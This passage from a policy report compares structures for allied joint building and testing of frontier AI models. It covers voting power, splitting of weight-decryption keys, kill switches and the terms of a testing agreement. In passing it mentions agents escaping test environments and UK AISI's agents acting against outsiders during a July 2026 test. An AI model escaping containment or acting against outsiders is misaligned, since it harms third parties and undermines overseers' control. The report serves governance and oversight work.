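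The case for stopping the research is much weaker. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but argues that slowing research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer who also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Two companies had already found weaknesses separately, and open models are only a few months behind the leading models at hacking, so a pause in American laboratories might gain defenders little time. It would also stop those laboratories from finding the next weakness first.

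Goldwasser and Soghoian's objection applies to any plan to guard AI findings like centrifuge designs, although they were not discussing weapons programmes. Urenco's partners could keep a design from most of the world because few organisations could develop one, whereas anyone might discover a mathematical weakness. Belfield's nuclear comparison is therefore more convincing for chips and weights, which governments can count or lock up, than for a model's findings.

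Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He called the discovery new and valid, but referred reporters to the NSA for questions about who had made it and why the details were secret. Close allies can therefore warn each other through existing intelligence links, though the American side still controls what the public may know.

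A clearance rule would make joint testing harder. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might be unable to read their own work if the United States classified it. A British tester who found a similar weakness with an American model could also lose access to their own findings. Before a test, allies would need to agree on who may read a dangerous result and when the secrecy ends.

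### Testing a model and building one

An ally needs much less access to test a model than to help build it. A tester needs only enough to reach a reliable finding, and only until the test is done. Belfield expects independent tests to require "structured access" (access within agreed limits) and perhaps the weights themselves.

The British-Norwegian warhead detector is a good precedent for a narrow test, because it lets inspectors settle an agreed question without revealing anything else. Urenco's sealed centrifuges are a less suitable precedent. The plant's staff can tell whether the centrifuges work from the enriched uranium, without seeing inside them. A model's faults may not show in its answers, so sealing the model off from safety testers could make their test useless.

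A country that helps build a model needs the right to change it and to reuse what the partners have learned. Suppose Britain and Japan pay a developer to work with them on a model that defends power networks. If Britain later wants to retrain it on records of attacks against British companies, it will need the weights, the training code and permission to use both, and someone will have to check that the safeguards still work afterwards. Japan may want Britain's improvements for its own version, and Britain may object if Japan then wants to give them to South Korea. Japan and the United States likewise had to settle who could use improvements to the F-2, and the GCAP partners have yet to settle what happens when they disagree about an export.

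Weapons programmes are in one respect a better guide to building AI jointly than to testing it jointly, because governments that pay for a model can set terms before the work starts. But a partner that can retrain the model on its own computers must hold a complete copy of the weights, so each such partner adds another place from which they could be stolen.

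## Structures for building and testing models jointly

A testing agreement can leave a model's weights with its developer, but countries that build a model together have to decide who will hold them. Researchers have worked out plans for three kinds of joint project. The United States could lead a partnership with its allies, states could jointly own a project under a treaty, or a group of middle powers could build a model without the United States. A more modest option is a network of national testers, whose members would have a guaranteed right to examine the leading models but would not build one.

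None of these structures exists yet. The table is based on the most detailed plan for each joint project, and its last column lists terms that testers could ask for.

| | US-led partnership | Treaty organisation | Middle-power consortium | Testing network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | A secure US site, perhaps with copies at licensed bodies in allied countries | The founding members, each with part of an encrypted file | The consortium's company | The developers |
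| Who pays | Governments, companies and investors | Members, in proportion to their shares | Mainly the members' treasuries | Each government pays its own testers |
| Who may start a test or publish the results | The US government, after consulting allies | A simple majority, which the United States has alone | The company, on terms still to be agreed | Any member, within agreed limits |
| Who may halt a release | The US government | Any group that can block a two-thirds vote | The company, under pressure from its governments | Nobody jointly |
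| How members leave | They withdraw | The draft treaty has no exit clause | They forfeit what they paid in | They give notice |

### A partnership led by the United States

Under Belfield's plan, the US government, its allies and the main AI and chip companies would build one very large computing cluster and train frontier models on it. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a closer precedent, because CERN's research has little military use, whereas rivals would try hard to steal a frontier model.

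In 2024 he expected the largest clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030, more than most companies could risk. Allies could share that cost and supply things the United States lacks, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chips, and cheap electricity from Canada or Scandinavia. Companies would join because they could profit from the models. If the pilot went well, the partnership would get the newest chips first, and private developers outside it would find it increasingly hard to compete.

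The F-35 is a weaker precedent for jointly funding an AI cluster than Belfield suggests. He puts the jet's initial research and development at $400 billion, about twelve times GAO's 2003 estimate for the development phase. Allies would have to pay far more for a shared cluster than they did for a share in the jet.

Partners would also get little formal control. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per country and votes weighted by contribution, but expects the US government to reject all three for fear of deadlock or being outvoted. It would make the decisions itself after informing or consulting its partners, who could object or leave. He argues that it would still have to keep most of them broadly content. Turkey and Britain had similar influence in the F-35 programme, but neither got everything it had expected.

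Belfield offers two ways to give partners access to the finished model:

1. Users in every member country send queries to the central cluster.
2. The project sends the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which can retrain the model for local needs and serve local users.

Central access keeps the weights in one well-guarded place, but an American order could cut off every ally in an afternoon, as one did in June 2026. Licensed copies would let an ally keep using its existing model during a dispute, though it would still depend on the United States for the next one. The project would also have to deliver each copy safely, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an earlier paper that Belfield co-wrote, calls the secure transfer of weights "an extremely challenging problem".

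Belfield compares the licensed copies to reactor fuel that a central enrichment plant sends to power stations under inspectors' supervision. But inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing it, while they can't detect that a model has been copied by checking that the original is still there.

In his own judgement, his partnership ranks above private and purely national projects on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. The ranking on misuse is hard to reconcile with his account of decision-making, because other governments can restrain Washington only if they have some power to stop it. Merging the main projects could also slow progress on safety. The 2024 paper notes the objection that separate teams trying different methods may learn faster and then share what works.

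*Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies' heads, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, proposed the coalition at the G7 summit in June to shape international rules and standards for AI. This would be a much smaller step than combining their training runs.

### Shared ownership under a treaty

In a treaty organisation, member states would own the project and vote on its decisions. CERN is one example. *Young Physicists' Forum*, a report on how to organise a future particle accelerator, explains that CERN's member countries fund an international organisation that runs the projects autonomously. Governments would probably not give an AI laboratory that much freedom, because they would want a say before it released a dangerous model.

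Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, gave governments more control. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes how it worked in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964. Members invested money and received satellite service, a financial return and free access to the technical data. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other firms to build it.

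Votes depended on use, which the members estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. For some of them, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan held exactly 8.5 per cent between them, so if all three sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

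The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it chose a joint project because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to accept ground stations on their territory. It also expected its technical lead to shrink, so it was willing to accept weaker terms later in exchange for a quick start. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped its vote at 40 per cent and ended COMSAT's management after a transition. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would have less reason to make a similar trade over AI if it expected its lead to grow.

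Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a draft treaty based on this history. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would stop training frontier models outside the project. Half the computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries.

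The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Later members and countries that followed the rules would share the remaining equity. Companies could buy some of it but could not vote. A simple majority would settle ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

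The second condition gives the allies most of their protection, because any four of the nine founders could block a release, even with only a few per cent of the votes. But the draft treaty at the end of the same document omits that condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The United States could then outvote all eight of its founding partners if enough later members sided with it.

Scientific projects have used similar protections. According to *TESLA Technical Design Report Part I*, a plan for a particle collider, an ordinary decision at the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility needs votes representing at least half of the shares, and no more than half of the partners may oppose it. The report says smaller partners will identify with a project only if it protects minority partners effectively.

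Forethought thinks the United States would join the treaty to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Companies that won contracts could do training runs three to ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. But a developer that didn't win one would have to give up frontier training, and so would have strong reason to oppose the treaty.

Treaties are also slow to change. *An Exploration of Possible Governance Models* (2021), written for a network of gravitational-wave observatories, describes a government convention as durable, powerful and inflexible. Such a convention suits an observatory better than it suits AI, where the leading models change every few months. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* raised a more basic objection, that a project with many members might be unable to stop the technology from spreading.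 Forethought itself worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power, and describes its 2026 proposal as work in progress that it does not plan to develop further.

### What a share of the votes is worth

Suppose partners A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20 votes in a joint project, and a decision needs 67. Three combinations can pass it:

- A and B, with 80 votes
- A and C, with 70 votes
- A, B and C, with 100 votes

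A can't pass anything alone but can block everything, because B and C have only 50 votes between them.

The Banzhaf index measures voting power by counting how often each partner is decisive, meaning that a winning combination would lose without it. When only A and B vote in favour, both are decisive, and the same is true of A and C. When all three vote in favour, only A is decisive, because A would still win with only C (70 votes) or only B (80 votes). A is therefore decisive three times, and B and C once each. Dividing by the total of five gives A 3/5 of the power and B and C 1/5 each.

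B has half as many votes again as C but no more power. Changing the number of votes needed can shift power without changing anyone's share of the votes:

| Votes needed | Combinations that pass | A's power | B's power | C's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | A+B, A+C, A+B+C | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 75 | A+B, A+B+C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 81 | A+B+C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

C should therefore check the threshold before it pays for its 20 votes. If a decision needs 75, those votes never matter.

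The effect also appears in the International Monetary Fund, for which *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) calculates the index. Australia has 1.33 per cent of the votes, but its share of the power is 1.23 per cent when a decision needs half the votes and 1.92 per cent when it needs 85 per cent of them. However, the index treats all combinations as equally likely, and allies that depend on A for their defence may rarely vote against it.

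If A alone holds the weights, even 3/5 understates its power. Suppose A proposes to retrain the model for its own navy. B and C vote against it, so it fails with only A's 50 votes. A's engineers can retrain the model anyway, and B and C may never find out. Or suppose all three agree that C may test the next version, but A changes its mind on the morning of the test. C can't run the test without the model, even though the decision is still valid. B and C can withhold their next payment, but that won't get them the model.

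### Splitting the decryption key

The partners could reduce A's control by encrypting the weights and splitting the key. Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The partners' software draws the line y = 7 + 4x and gives each partner one point on it: A gets (1, 11), B gets (2, 15) and C gets (3, 19). Any two partners can draw the line through their points and follow it back to x = 0, where y is 7. One partner alone can't, because countless lines pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and a special kind of arithmetic, so that one point reveals nothing about the key.

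To require all three partners, the software uses a curve that takes three points to identify. The choice between the two methods is a choice between the report's two dangers. Suppose each partner has a 10 per cent chance of losing its part to a thief, and separately a 10 per cent chance of being unable or unwilling to supply it when the others need it:

| | Any two parts work | All three parts needed |
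|---|---|---|
| Chance that a thief gets enough parts | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the partners can't decrypt the model | 2.8% | 27.1% |

The three-part key is much harder to steal, but it lets any partner stop the others from using the model. The two-part key still works if one partner leaves, but it lets B and C use the model against A's wishes, even though they couldn't win a vote without A. If the partners want the key to match their votes, they can split it in half, giving one half to A and a copy of the other to each of B and C. Using the model would then require A and at least one other partner.

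Forethought's plan has the same mismatch. The partners could decrypt the weights only if two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, agreed. If each founder held one equal part, six allies could decrypt the weights without the United States, even though it would have 52 per cent of the votes. Washington would probably demand a part required for any decryption.

Neither kind of key protects a copy that someone has already decrypted to run the model. Confidential computing makes such a copy harder to save, though not impossible for the machine's owner. Training also exposes the weights, because the cluster produces them before anyone can encrypt the finished file. If the cluster is in A's territory, A could keep an unencrypted copy and never need the key.

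Some proposals would therefore control the computers instead. Belfield describes chips that would begin a training run only after every partner had approved it with a digital signature. This would give each partner a veto over new models, but engineers would first have to develop such chips without making them much slower or more expensive. Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to a "kill switch" for the data centres, mainly to deter the United States from seizing them. However, a single government might then be able to shut down the whole project.

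### Middle powers without the United States

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place that hosts no frontier developer but can still influence how companies use models there. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models, but with less computing power than the study's frontier threshold.

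Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that such countries could compete if they pooled their resources. They estimate that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. They think the computing power that Europe and its partners have or could soon build would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. They add that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China. That figure can include people from those countries who have spent their careers in California and may not want to leave.

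A more detailed plan came from Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, which he wrote days after the American export order in June. The European Union, Canada and Australia would begin, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join if they lost faith in Washington. He puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them | 275–300 |
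| Payments to people and industries the project might harm | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power at the start | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |

Leicht claims only that these figures are of the right order of magnitude. A company with a small, powerful group of founders would run the project, and each government would appoint a senior official to deal with it. Members would commit most of their money and facilities in advance and couldn't take them back if they left. This should discourage the United States from luring members away one at a time, but a member that left because it was unhappy with the company's safety record would also lose what it had committed.

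The plan could go ahead without American consent, but it needs American chips. If Washington blocked their sale, the members would threaten to withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that US companies need. Leicht calls this highly risky. He also dismisses a cheaper project that stays a few months behind the leaders, because it would not help if the United States cut off access to the best models. The rapid progress of open-weight models supports him, since anyone can already download a model only a few months behind. A government might still pay for a model it could trust more than a Chinese one.

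Leicht doubts that this will happen, because cautious governments won't risk $500 billion on unproven technology. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) agrees that middle powers can't match the United States or China in every part of AI, and advises them not to cut valuable ties. The real projects are much smaller than the one Leicht describes. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* describes a non-profit effort by France, Germany and the European Commission, planned for early 2026. Leicht says the Commission has weakened it. In May, about 30 researchers and other participants met in Paris to plan a shared open model, according to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*.

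France and Germany have had another reason for caution since their joint fighter programme collapsed in June. Even a successful consortium would give its members only their own model to test, and they would still have to ask for access to American models.

### A network of testers with guaranteed access

A testing network would cost far less and would leave the weights where they are. Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain took a small step towards one on 9 November 2026, when they signed a declaration in Paris with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also supported independent third-party evaluation and said the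 existing Network could help make results comparable.

Government.nl publishes the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) as a "diplomatic statement". The first list of signatories did not include the United States, Britain or Google. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks means of enforcement. The declaration's promise to build a common framework doesn't entitle a tester in Ottawa to see any particular model.

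Companies might accept firmer terms if one joint test replaced separate tests in ten countries. Constantin reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international testing forum at the G7 summit. The US government has less to gain, because it already has its own testers and early access. Allied testers could still offer it language skills, a second opinion and warnings about attacks abroad. If that weren't enough, the allies could require testing before a model is sold in their markets, but their own hospitals and companies would suffer if the developer stayed away.

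Cavanaugh and Camilleri doubt that UK AISI should depend so heavily on early access to models, which would take legislation to guarantee. They suggest that it also set standards for private testing firms and study ways to verify AI systems and trace what agents do. This work would be useful, and the US government couldn't easily interrupt it. But Britain wouldn't learn from it what an unreleased model can do, and learning that is the best reason to have a network.

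### The terms of a testing agreement

Intelsat's founders started with an interim agreement and negotiated the permanent one later. Allied testers could do the same, perhaps with an interim agreement that lasts two years. Governments and developers would both have to sign, because either can stop a test.

The agreement would first guarantee access to every model above an agreed level of ability, so that the parties don't have to renegotiate for each release. It would list the kinds of access testers get, including access to versions without safeguards, and the US government would issue any export licence in advance. Washington would insist on a national security exception, which could make the guarantee meaningless if it were broad. To limit the exception, the parties could require a written reason for each suspension of access and let the suspension expire after, say, 14 days unless a senior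 official renewed it. A government could still keep renewing a suspension, but it would have to do so openly.

**Deadlines** would stop an American review from using up all the time before a release. Testers might get at least the 20 working days that the EU's code of practice suggests for most tests. If the United States went first, the others would get access automatically at its deadline, even if it had not finished. Developers would object that even a month is a long delay when competitors release new models several times a year. A reasonable compromise is to let the release go ahead once the period ends, even if the testers want longer, unless national law requires otherwise. The testers might then miss something, but a small institute could not hold up a product indefinitely.

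**Notice before withdrawal** needs different rules for leaving the agreement and for interrupting a test. A member could leave on six months' notice, provided it completed the tests already under way. A developer could close an account at once if someone stole a password or an agent escaped its test environment, but would have to explain why within two days and restore access once the testers had fixed the problem. In practice, a developer can cut off a hosted model in minutes whatever it has signed. To make the promise harder to break, the parties could place an encrypted copy of the model in an enclave at a neutral site and split the key. Many developers would refuse because an extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

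Findings should go to the developer first, so it can fix a flaw before others hear of it. After a fixed period, the testers would tell the other governments, but only named officials would receive working jailbreaks or details of software flaws. The testers would publish the rest in a common format, and a developer could ask them to remove dangerous details but not embarrassing conclusions. No government could use secrecy rules to stop testers from reading their own work. Intelligence agencies would dislike that term, and members outside the Five Eyes would complain that they got warnings late. The agreement could at least require that every member whose networks are at risk learns enough to protect them.

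Liability became a practical question in July 2026, when UK AISI's agents acted against outsiders during a test. The tester should normally pay for harm caused by poor containment, and the developer for harm caused by a fault it knew about and concealed. Theft of model weights is harder to cover, because a model may be worth billions of dollars, far more than any institute could pay. Small countries might stop testing if damages were unlimited, but a low limit would leave the developer with most of the loss, and it might then prefer to share nothing. Governments could back their testers up to an agreed sum, much as Australia has promised to compensate its submarine suppliers for nuclear losses.

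**Dispute settlement** would have to work quickly. A standing panel of cleared technical experts could decide within a week whether a test was safe or whether a finding was too dangerous to publish, and arbitrators could settle financial claims later. The Treaty of Cardiff's arbitration clause would be a better starting point than GCAP's consultations. The United States is unlikely to let foreign experts overrule it on security, so the agreement should also say what happens while a dispute continues. The safest rule for testers is that they keep the access they already have until the panel decides, because otherwise whoever controls the model could win by waiting until its release.
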